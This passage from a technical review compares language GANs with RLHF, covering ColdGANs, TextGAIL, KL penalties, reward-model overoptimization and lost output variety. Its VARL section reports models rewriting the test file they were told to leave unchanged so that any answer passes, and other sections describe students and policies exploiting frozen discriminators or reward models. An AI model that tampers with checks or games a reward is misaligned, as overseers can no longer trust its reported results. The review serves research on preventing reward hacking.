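*ColdGANs* (Scialom et al.) instead gave the generator a much better start. It used T5-small, a pretrained network with 60 million parameters, as both generator and discriminator, and trained both by likelihood on the task before the adversarial stage.

They blamed the instability of earlier GANs on sampling at temperature 1, which almost always lets at least one very improbable word into a 20-word text. Their generator instead samples at a low temperature, such as 0.2. To keep the expected gradient correct, each sample $x$ gets the weight

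$$w(x) = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{\hat{p}_\theta(x)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is its probability at temperature 1 and $\hat{p}_\theta$ its probability under the colder sampling. Suppose that at every step one word has a probability of 80% and another 20%. At temperature 0.2, the generator picks the likelier word 99.9% of the time, so 98% of its 20-word texts consist only of likelier words. Such a text has a probability of just 1.2% at temperature 1, so its weight is about 0.012. The method's stability may therefore come partly from small updates, though an optimiser such as Adam would undo some of the shrinkage.

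Scialom and colleagues tested three tasks. In the first, generating news sentences without a prompt, the GAN at temperature 1 did worse than likelihood training, but two colder versions did better across the whole temperature sweep. The table shows results for the other two, which were writing a question about a passage to fit a given answer and summarising news. BLEU-4 measures overlap with a human-written reference. "Mixed" sampling combines a temperature of 0.2 with nucleus sampling, and BART is a larger pretrained network with 400 million parameters.

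| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, likelihood only | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| T5-small, GAN at temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 |
| T5-small, GAN at temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 |
| T5-small, GAN with mixed sampling | 20.55 | 16.86 |
| BART, likelihood only | 22.68 | 17.87 |
| BART, GAN with mixed sampling | 23.05 | 18.17 |

Ordinary adversarial training made a good generator worse, and the lower-temperature versions improved it by less than a point. These gains are probably real, since the standard deviation of BLEU-4 over ten runs of the mixed version was less than 0.09.

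Three judges also rated the questions from 1 to 5. Adversarial training raised BART's fluency score from 3.80 to 4.36 but lowered its answerability score from 4.11 to 4.01. Questions written by people scored 3.66 for fluency and 4.22 for answerability, so the adversarial stage moved the generator away from human text on both measures. This fits a drift towards safe, well-formed phrasing better than it fits a generator learning to match human writing.

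### Real text in the adversarial stage

Some early systems, such as Li and colleagues' dialogue system, kept returning to likelihood training. In TextGAIL, Wu and colleagues got the same effect by mixing human-written text with the generator's own samples. Human text made up 30% of each batch at first, and its share then declined. They gave each human text a fixed reward of 2. A policy-gradient update with a fixed positive reward raises the text's log-probability, as likelihood training does.

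The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, first trained by likelihood on part of the data. The discriminator, which compared a real text with a generated one, was RoBERTa, also pretrained and about the same size. Wu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to change a text's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. PPO limits how far the generator moves from its previous version, so the generator could still drift from the pretrained model over many rounds, although Wu and colleagues said PPO would keep it close. If each round allowed an increase of 20%, a text could become six times as probable after ten rounds.

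They removed one part at a time on CommonGEN, a task of writing a sentence that uses a few given words.

| Version | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full TextGAIL | 14.9 |
| Discriminator without pretraining | 16.9 |
| Discriminator judges one text at a time | 17.3 |
| No PPO | 111.1 (diverged) |
| No human text in the batches | 132.6 (diverged) |
| SeqGAN's method with pretrained networks | 140.4 (diverged) |

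Pretraining alone was not enough. Even with PPO, the generator lost what it had learned when the batches contained no real text.

Human judges preferred TextGAIL's output to that of a likelihood-trained GPT-2 by 60% to 35% on CommonGEN sentences and by 61% to 23% on story endings. On captions and news, where the generator had no prompt, the difference was not significant. Wu and colleagues suggested that a discriminator gives more useful rewards when it can check a text against its context.

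Some of TextGAIL's advantage may also come from RoBERTa's pretraining and not from adversarial training as such. Its RoBERTa-based discriminator picked the sensible ending to a story 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the likelihood-trained GPT-2. Without RoBERTa's pretraining, the discriminator scored 51%, about the same as guessing. The GAN could therefore draw on two pretrained networks, while the likelihood baseline had only one.

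### A penalty for leaving the reference model

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) pretrained a recurrent network on melodies, but its tunes wandered and repeated notes. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from a fixed copy of the pretrained model.

Earlier work had used likelihood training only to get reinforcement learning started, and the reward then overwrote the pretrained model. Jaques and colleagues objected that such rewards are incomplete. Rules of harmony don't describe everything that makes a melody good, so the generator should keep what it learned from real music wherever the rules are silent. In the notation that later work uses, the generator $\pi$ maximises

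$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fixed reference model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible generator is

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is a constant, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a text that scores 0.1 more than another becomes 2.7 times as probable relative to it as in the reference model.

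The penalty is equivalent to two rewards: $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$, which favors text that is probable under the reference model, and an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$. Jaques and colleagues also tried the first reward without the entropy bonus, in which case the best policy is to write the same sequence every time. Shi and colleagues used only the entropy bonus, which is equivalent to the penalty with a reference model that assigns every text the same probability.

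The idea of penalising divergence from a default policy came from control theory. Jaques and colleagues applied it to a pretrained sequence model and reported that listeners found the resulting melodies significantly more pleasing than the original model's. The method also produced more valid molecules when the sequences were chemical formulas.

Likelihood updates and a penalty on divergence from a reference model protect against different failures. Suppose texts A and B each make up half of real text, and C is nonsense that fools the discriminator. The reference model writes C once in a million attempts. The table shows the best generator for these fixed rewards when either the log-likelihood of real text or the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1.

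| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0.0001% |
| Likelihood mixed in | 12.5% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| KL penalty | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.01% |

Likelihood updates require the generator to keep some probability on every real text, but they don't stop it from putting the rest on nonsense. The KL penalty strongly discourages nonsense because the reference model almost never writes it, but it protects low-scoring real texts less than likelihood updates do. If C didn't exist and both weights were 0.02, B would keep a probability of 0.005% with the KL penalty and 4.8% with likelihood updates mixed in.

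In a GAN, the next round of discriminator training should lower C's score, so nonsense is less of a danger than with a frozen reward. This may be why alternating adversarial training with likelihood training was often sufficient for language GANs.

### Is the adversary necessary at all?

A discriminator trained to optimality against the reference model has the logit $\log(p_{\text{real}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. By the formula for $\pi^*$, if this logit is the reward and $\beta = 1$, the best generator is exactly $p_{\text{real}}$. In theory, then, the discriminator would need to be trained only once.

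Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Are GANs overkill for NLP?*, proved a related result for discriminators that are far from optimal. Let $f(x)$ be a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and let $a$ be the amount by which its average on generated text exceeds its average on the real training texts. Now make suspicious texts less probable:

$$q'(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x)\,e^{-a f(x)}$$

where $q$ is the current generator. This is $\pi^*$ again, with $-f$ as the reward and $\beta = 1/a$. The average loss on the training texts changes by $a\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[f] + \log Z$. Since $\log Z$ is at most $-a\,\mathbb{E}_q[f] + a^2/2$, the loss falls by at least $a^2 - a^2/2 = a^2/2$.

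Anything that lets a discriminator recognise generated text can therefore be used to increase the model's likelihood. Conversely, if one model has a lower loss than another, the ratio of their probabilities can serve as a discriminator. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues concluded that adversarial training is a roundabout way to reach the goal that likelihood training pursues directly.

The guaranteed gain is small because a yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in the optimal logit. In the example with 1,600-bit strings, the best discriminator is right 98% of the time, so $a = 0.96$ and the loss falls by at least 0.46 per string, compared with the generator's total excess loss of about 8.

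Computing $Z$ would also mean summing over every possible text, so the proof instead uses a discriminator that is given the opening of a *real* text followed by one more token, either real or generated. The sum then covers only the vocabulary. If this discriminator has an average advantage of $b$ over texts of $N$ tokens, the step lowers the loss per text by at least $Nb^2/2$. Repeating the step until the advantage drops below a threshold $\epsilon$ takes at most $2L/(N\epsilon^2)$ rounds, where $L$ is the initial loss per text.

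Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested a single step on SeqGAN with synthetic sequences of 20 tokens, and the loss fell by at least the predicted amount. With Grover's loss of 2.2 per token and a threshold of 0.01, the full procedure could take up to 44,000 rounds, each adding another discriminator to the finished model. The proof is therefore better read as an argument about what likelihood training can achieve than as a practical training method. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, an earlier version of the paper, suggests that developers may prefer to train a larger model in the first place.

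The guarantee has limited application to real systems, partly because it concerns only loss on the training texts. A discriminator that has memorised those texts lowers the loss on them without making the generator better at new text.

A generator can pass the one-token test and still write whole texts that are easy to detect. For the generator that writes a 1 with probability 0.55 instead of 0.50, the best one-token discriminator has an advantage of only 0.05, so a threshold of 0.06 would accept this generator unchanged, even though its longer strings are easy to detect. A language GAN's discriminator reads text that the generator wrote by itself, so it can penalise small errors that add up.

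The most important assumption is that the generator can be expanded to incorporate the discriminator. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an example of what happens when it can't. Suppose a model of people's ages can only spread probability evenly from 0 to some maximum. Likelihood training must set the maximum at 119, the age of the oldest person alive, because any lower value would give that person's age zero probability and make the loss infinite. About a sixth of the people the model generates are then over 100, which anyone would notice. A lower maximum would make the generated ages harder to tell from real ones. They therefore don't claim that likelihood training is always better.

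Developers who train a small model to imitate a large one are in this position by choice. A student model with 3 billion parameters probably can't reproduce everything GPT-5-Chat might write, and advice to train a larger model doesn't help someone who needs a small one.

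## Is overoptimization of a reward model the same failure?

RLHF also penalises a language model for moving away from its reference model, but its reward model usually stays fixed during training. The language model can therefore keep searching until it finds answers that the reward model scores too highly. Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a model can be optimised before that happens, and its introduction lists discriminators alongside reward models as fixed proxies with this weakness.

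### The gold-reward experiment

Tracking true quality would have taken too many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which answer this "gold" model scored higher. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs, then optimised a language model against a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

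They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without any training. The alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, normally without a KL penalty. They measured the distance from the initial model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The gold score followed these curves:

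$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it, and both values differ between the methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, reinforcement learning peaks at a KL divergence of 20 and loses all the improvement at a KL divergence of 148.

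Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

One question in the paper is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When a small proxy picked the best of 10 answers, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it chose a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions don't follow the average curve closely. From 30,000 answers, the proxy chose one about a pothole being a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model scored it higher than the sponge, so the gold model evidently makes mistakes too. The experiment can't detect errors that the gold model shares with its proxies.

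Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It limited the KL divergence the model reached but didn't raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

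Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers with a proxy score 2 points above average then have gold scores 1 point above average, on average. Noise accounts for half the apparent gain, but answers with higher proxy scores still tend to have higher gold scores. A decline requires systematic errors on answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

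The same curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula from reinforcement learning to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality.

Preference data limits how much optimization is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about the others. If a share $p$ of answers suits a given prompt, a model can at best pick the highest of about $2pM$ draws. The average gain for a KL divergence of $K$ is therefore at most

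$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

When $p$ is 1%, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million raises the limit set by the data from $2.5\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$, and the useful KL divergence from about 3 to about 10. Results from experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted shape. The bound accounts for gains leveling off, but not for the later decline.

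### No direction and the wrong direction

A dominant discriminator often leaves the generator with no training signal, whereas an exploited reward model gives a clear but misleading one. Collapse onto text that the discriminator scores highly looks more like overoptimization, since the generator is optimized too far against a clear signal.

| | Discriminator dominance | Collapse onto a favourite | Overoptimization |
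|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between rewards | Tiny or meaningless | Clear | Clear |
| Generator's average reward | Stays low | Rises until the discriminator retrains | Keeps rising |
| What suffers | Progress | Variety | True quality |

A researcher who co-wrote the 2022 scaling-law paper objected to this comparison in a forum comment. In the paper's experiments, the reward model learned only from the original language model's answers, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples. The researcher expected such retraining to reduce overoptimization and thought GAN mode collapse was largely unrelated to it.

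The objection is right that collapse doesn't require a mistaken reward. A language model that maximises even a perfect reward will write only the top-scoring answer, so it loses variety even though its answers are as good as possible. A mistaken reward can also lower quality without causing collapse. For example, a model might make every answer worse by padding it to 1,000 words, yet cover as many different ideas as before.

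Another difference is that retraining brings a reward model closer to a fixed target, while a discriminator's target changes with the generator's output. The reward model's target is fixed because a person's preference between two answers doesn't depend on how often the language model writes them. Old comparisons therefore remain valid, and new ones add information.

Between updates, the discriminator is a fixed reward model, and the generator can exploit its errors in the same way, so the distinction is less clear during that time.

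### Freezing a discriminator

Chi and colleagues tested this with Generative Adversarial Distillation, their method for imitating GPT-5-Chat. They trained the student on the teacher's answers for one epoch, then trained a discriminator on the student's output for two. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student to maximise the discriminator's score. Within about 300 steps, the student was producing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

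The frozen discriminator had been trained on pairwise comparisons with the loss commonly used in RLHF, and against only one version of the student. It was effectively a reward model, except that "better" meant "written by GPT-5-Chat". The student's behaviour fits Gao and colleagues' account of a proxy that fails on answers unlike its training data. Wiliński and colleagues also got very long answers after freezing their much simpler discriminator.

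Excessive length is the only sign of reward hacking that Chi and colleagues describe, and student models with a co-trained discriminator still wrote longer answers than GPT-5-Chat. The comparison shows that retraining the discriminator can keep an exploit from escalating, but a milder version may remain.

### VARL and the editable test

Damani and colleagues tested whether a co-trained discriminator could protect a different reward that was easy to cheat. Their method, called VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), multiplies a pass-or-fail check by the discriminator's score:

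$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}]\times D(\phi(y))$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the part or description of answer $y$ that the discriminator receives.

The discriminator trains for 20 steps before the generator starts learning. The only generated answers it trains on are ones that pass the check, so it can't succeed just by spotting wrong answers. Half of these come from the latest samples, and half are drawn at random from all earlier ones.

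Damani and colleagues measured cheating mainly on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic puzzle. For example, the model might have to make 56 from 2, 29 and 54, which it can do with 54/2 + 29. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. The model is instructed to leave the test unchanged, but its reward comes from running whatever test it returns. It can therefore skip the arithmetic and rewrite the test so that anything passes. The researchers also ran each solution against the original test and counted it as a hack if it passed only the returned test.

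They started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from demonstrations by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 10% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning on the returned test alone then produced hacking rates above 96% at all three KL weights tried (0, 0.001 and 0.01). With VARL, the hacking rate was about 1%. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, close to that of a model trained on the original test.

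VARL's model did discover the trick, but hacking rose around step 30 and soon fell back to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggested that the discriminator learned to recognise hacks once they became common in the generator's output. The formula for an optimal discriminator supports this. If hacks make up 90% of the generator's passing answers and 10% of the demonstrations, a hack scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution scores 0.9.

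However, the same formula predicts that hacking will settle near 10%, where hacks and honest solutions both score 0.5. The actual rate was 1%, lower than in the demonstrations. Perhaps the model's altered tests looked different from o4-mini's, so the discriminator could still distinguish them. The model may also have stopped sampling hacks before the discriminator scored them higher than honest solutions.

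The KL penalty may have failed simply because it was too weak to deter cheating. Damani and colleagues instead attributed the failure to the penalty working on individual tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole answer, but the expected divergences of the tokens add up to the divergence of the whole answer. If the reference model cheated 10% of the time, as the demonstrations did, switching to constant cheating would produce a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty would reduce a reward of 1 by only 0.023. The weight would have to be about 35 times larger before honest work at 20% accuracy earned more reward than cheating, after subtracting the penalty, and such a strong penalty might also keep the model from improving at arithmetic. The experiment shows that weak KL penalties fail, but it didn't test strong ones.

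Multiplying the two rewards rather than adding them mattered on this task. With addition, a hack with a discriminator score of 0.1 would still earn a total of 1.1, more than any honest attempt that failed. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

The story-writing experiment separates lost variety from lost quality. One model was trained only to win comparisons with human stories, judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.5, a stronger judge, preferred its stories slightly more often than VARL's. VARL had raised the win rate from 2% to 22%. By that measure, the model hadn't overoptimized. But more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, while almost none from the other methods were. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to human ones than those from any of the KL settings.

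Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent hacking. An altered test file is easy to spot, and the demonstrations mostly showed honest behaviour.

### Lost variety in RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their output less varied. Later measurements suggest that the narrowing can be severe. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a fall in the number of plausible next steps from about 12 to about 1.2 after tuning. Over ten steps, that would reduce the number of plausible continuations from about 60 billion to about six.

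Raising the temperature may not restore variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among equally likely options, and they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the most common choice's raw score was more than 14 points ahead. Even at temperature 2, that lead gives it odds of at least 1,100 to one.

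Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. Afterwards, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, each received answers that all meant the same thing. This may not be a problem when a question has one correct answer. The paper also cites work that traced one model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data, so some repetition comes from the training examples.

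The preference labels themselves can lead to narrow output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes typicality bias, the tendency of annotators to prefer familiar text. Suppose this bias adds $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to each answer's reward, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Among equally good answers, the optimal model's probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^2$, so two answers with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at 94% and 6%. Halving the softmax temperature has the same effect on the probabilities of two words.

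*Sample What You Say* (2026) points out that preference training also merges the views of different annotators. If 60% of them prefer formal answers and 40% prefer casual ones, a single reward model will score formal answers higher. A language model that maximises this score will never write a casual one.

A weak KL penalty can cause narrowing even when the reward is a correct pass-or-fail check. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this happens when the model can't represent the ideal result, which would keep all the reference model's correct answers and drop the wrong ones. Suppose training can produce either a varied model that is right 99% of the time, with a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, or a repetitive model that is always right, with a divergence of 6. Each model's score is its accuracy minus the penalty weight times its divergence. With a weight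 of 0.01, the varied model scores 0.98 and the repetitive one 0.94. With a weight of 0.001, the repetitive model scores higher, at 0.994 compared with 0.989.

A stronger penalty doesn't fully solve this problem. In *ARMOR* (2026), raising the penalty's weight sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence, which the penalty measures. The forward KL divergence, which rises when a model drops things the reference model would write, fell much more slowly. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that penalising forward KL instead preserves variety but lowers quality. It also reports that its own method, which adds a reward for novelty, makes output more varied at about the same quality.

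Most of these causes would remain even if the reward model predicted its annotators' choices perfectly, which supports the forum comment's distinction between collapse and overoptimization. New labels from the same annotators could correct a reward model's errors without making the language model's answers more varied.

### Retraining and hardening reward models

Gao and colleagues estimated how much retraining should help against overoptimization. Suppose developers divide a run of length $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. If every round follows the original curve, the final gold score is

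$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high. This can't continue forever, because the tenth reward model would have to allow as much improvement as the first.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter language model, small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Reward models from later rounds prevented that drop, but the gains became small after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

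Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. This fits the difference between preferences and discriminator scores, since old preferences stay valid. Ma and colleagues, by contrast, had to accept some bias in return for stability when they replayed old student answers to a discriminator.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting the language model from its original version in each round. When they continued from the latest version instead, as a GAN does, the model couldn't recover from early overoptimization, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attributed this partly to falling entropy, so a loss of variety can make overoptimization harder to undo even if the two have different causes. But their rounds lasted 6,000 steps, whereas a GAN usually updates its discriminator before the generator has changed much.

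Developers can also make a reward model harder to fool before training begins by combining several models, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the models from all rounds was no better than using the newest one, although combinations improved with larger reward models.

High benchmark accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark scored some gibberish above answers by GPT-5. Random token strings scored very low, so the errors appeared only when an optimiser searched for them. A co-trained discriminator would probably learn to reject such text soon after the generator began to produce it, but a frozen reward model can't adapt.

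Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on deliberately altered answers. Before this training, small spelling and word changes could push a rejected answer above the preferred one in 93% of cases, and afterward in 63%. Replacing words with plausible alternatives still worked in 97% of cases, down from 99%, though the attacker could make hundreds of edits.

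They then used the hardened reward models in RLHF. The resulting language models stayed closer to the reference model, and Gemini 3 Flash preferred their answers by 46% to 39% at the stronger of two KL penalties and by about 46% to 43% at the weaker one. Both results are consistent with less reward hacking. But they didn't track a gold reward during training, so the results can't show whether hardening moved the point where true quality starts to fall.

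## Why did RLHF succeed where language GANs failed?

Like language GANs, RLHF trains a language model on a learned score that the model can exploit, yet developers adopted RLHF widely while language GANs remained a research topic. The two methods differ in many ways, and no large experiment has tested those differences one at a time, but some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

### The recipe and its first results

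In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. People read four continuations of a text and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model, initialized as a copy of GPT-2 with a new output layer, to predict these choices. They then trained the language model on the reward model's score, using PPO and a KL penalty. With 5,000 choices as training data, the tuned model wrote continuations of fiction that people preferred to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description.

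Summaries took more feedback, 60,000 labels, and the timing of that feedback mattered. In one version, Ziegler and colleagues collected every label at the start, on the original model's summaries. In the other, they kept collecting labels as the model changed and retrained the reward model 19 times. People preferred the second version's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of news articles. The model trained on one-off feedback often got facts wrong, probably because its reward model had not been trained on summaries like the ones it later scored. On the fiction tasks, the timing made no difference. These comparisons are noisy, since a model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 for 60% of Reddit posts.

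Continuous labelling made quality control harder. The summariser mostly learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Copying kept its summaries accurate, and labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. The researchers missed this problem because labels arrived too fast to check carefully.

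Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected labels in large batches and trained the labellers closely. People preferred summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. People still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time after a correction for length. But when the researchers optimised hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

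Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe to general requests and produced InstructGPT:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 by likelihood on hired labellers' answers to about 13,000 prompts.
2. Sample four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, have labellers rank them, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher.
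3. Train the fine-tuned model on that score with PPO, and penalise its divergence from the model produced in step 1.

Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

### A stronger starting point

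GPT-3 could already write a good answer to many prompts, so reinforcement learning only had to make such answers more common. The final stage of training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% as much as GPT-3's pretraining. SeqGAN's small recurrent generator had learned only from the training data for its task, so the policy gradient had far fewer good samples to reinforce.

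Pretraining helps the reward model too. A choice among four continuations carries at most two bits, so Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000 choices carry little more than a kilobyte at most. That is far too little to teach a network what cheerful prose looks like, but it may be enough to pick out a property the network already represents.

Starting from a pretrained model doesn't prevent discriminator dominance, since good discriminators still recognise most text from pretrained models. It also isn't enough to make adversarial training work. Training diverged when Wu and colleagues applied SeqGAN's method to pretrained networks, and ordinary adversarial training made T5-small worse in the *ColdGANs* experiments.

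The best evidence against this explanation would be a small recurrent network that was trained only on its task's data, then outperformed likelihood training after further training on human preferences. *Sequence Tutor* comes closest, with a small network that generated more pleasing melodies after training with a KL penalty and a reward based on fixed rules of harmony. This suggests that a well-behaved reward can work without large-scale pretraining, though melodies are much simpler than English.

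### Comparisons between a model's own outputs

A discriminator is trained to identify the source of a text, so it can use any trait that distinguishes model text from human text. An RLHF reward model is instead trained to predict which answer people will prefer, and when both answers come from the same model, their source can't help it do so. Ziegler and colleagues mainly used comparisons like this, though some compared the tuned model's outputs with the original model's. Most of Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons came from their supervised models.

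Stiennon and colleagues are a partial exception. Of the 64,709 comparisons in their breakdown of the final reward models' training data, 28,242 (44%) include a human-written summary. Their reward model still couldn't succeed just by recognising human text, because the labels recorded which summary people preferred. Suppose people prefer the human summary 57% of the time, as they did against the large supervised model. A reward model that used only who wrote each summary would then score human text higher by $\log(0.57/0.43)$, or 0.28. A discriminator is trained to favour the human text every time, so the gap between its scores can grow without limit. Changing the label therefore probably mattered more than changing which texts were compared.

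The source of an answer becomes a useful cue again if all the preferred answers come from the same source. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) warns that a reward model trained on demonstrations and a different model's samples can learn verb choice or formatting instead of quality. It proposes using one model's samples from after fine-tuning as the good examples and its samples from before as the bad ones. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar problem in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Taking all the preferred answers from one model and all the rejected ones from another consistently gave worse results than using a wider mix of models. In some settings, style alone separated the two sides almost perfectly. *More is Less* (2025) warns of pitfalls in safety training with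 data from several models, including pairs of GPT-4o's answers and the trained model's own.

Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD) and RARO are evidence against this explanation, since both compare an expert's answers with the model's and still improve the model. In GAD, the teacher's style is part of what the student should learn, so rewarding stylistic cues does less harm than it would if the reward were meant to measure quality.

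### Quality instead of resemblance

A perfect language GAN would reproduce the flaws in its training data, because nobody could tell its text from that data. Training on human preferences can make a model better than its examples. Labellers gave the top score, 7, to 45% of summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model, but to only 23% of the human-written ones. A discriminator trained on those human summaries could have learned to treat unusually good coverage of a post as a sign that a model had written the summary.

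The new target also changed how success was measured. Caccia and colleagues judged language GANs on both quality and variety, so a GAN that wrote better but less varied text could still lose to a model trained by maximum likelihood. People who compare two RLHF answers to the same prompt don't see whether the model would give nearly the same answer again. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at temperature 0 in their final evaluations, which removes variation between attempts.

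Several language GANs would look successful by this standard. Judges clearly preferred Li and colleagues' adversarial dialogue system to its rival, and judged Shi and colleagues' captions to be real far more often than those of a likelihood-trained model. RLHF can remove so much variety that a tuned model might well lose to the model it was tuned from in a temperature sweep. Some of the contrast between the two methods therefore comes from differences in how they were tested. RLHF's test was also closer to what chatbot users wanted, because one good answer usually matters more to them than a faithful range of answers.

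Rewarding a model for resembling example text can raise the quality of its output when the examples are better than the model's own text. GAD, RARO and energy-based fine-tuning all improved quality this way, so the reward doesn't have to measure quality directly.

### New information from people

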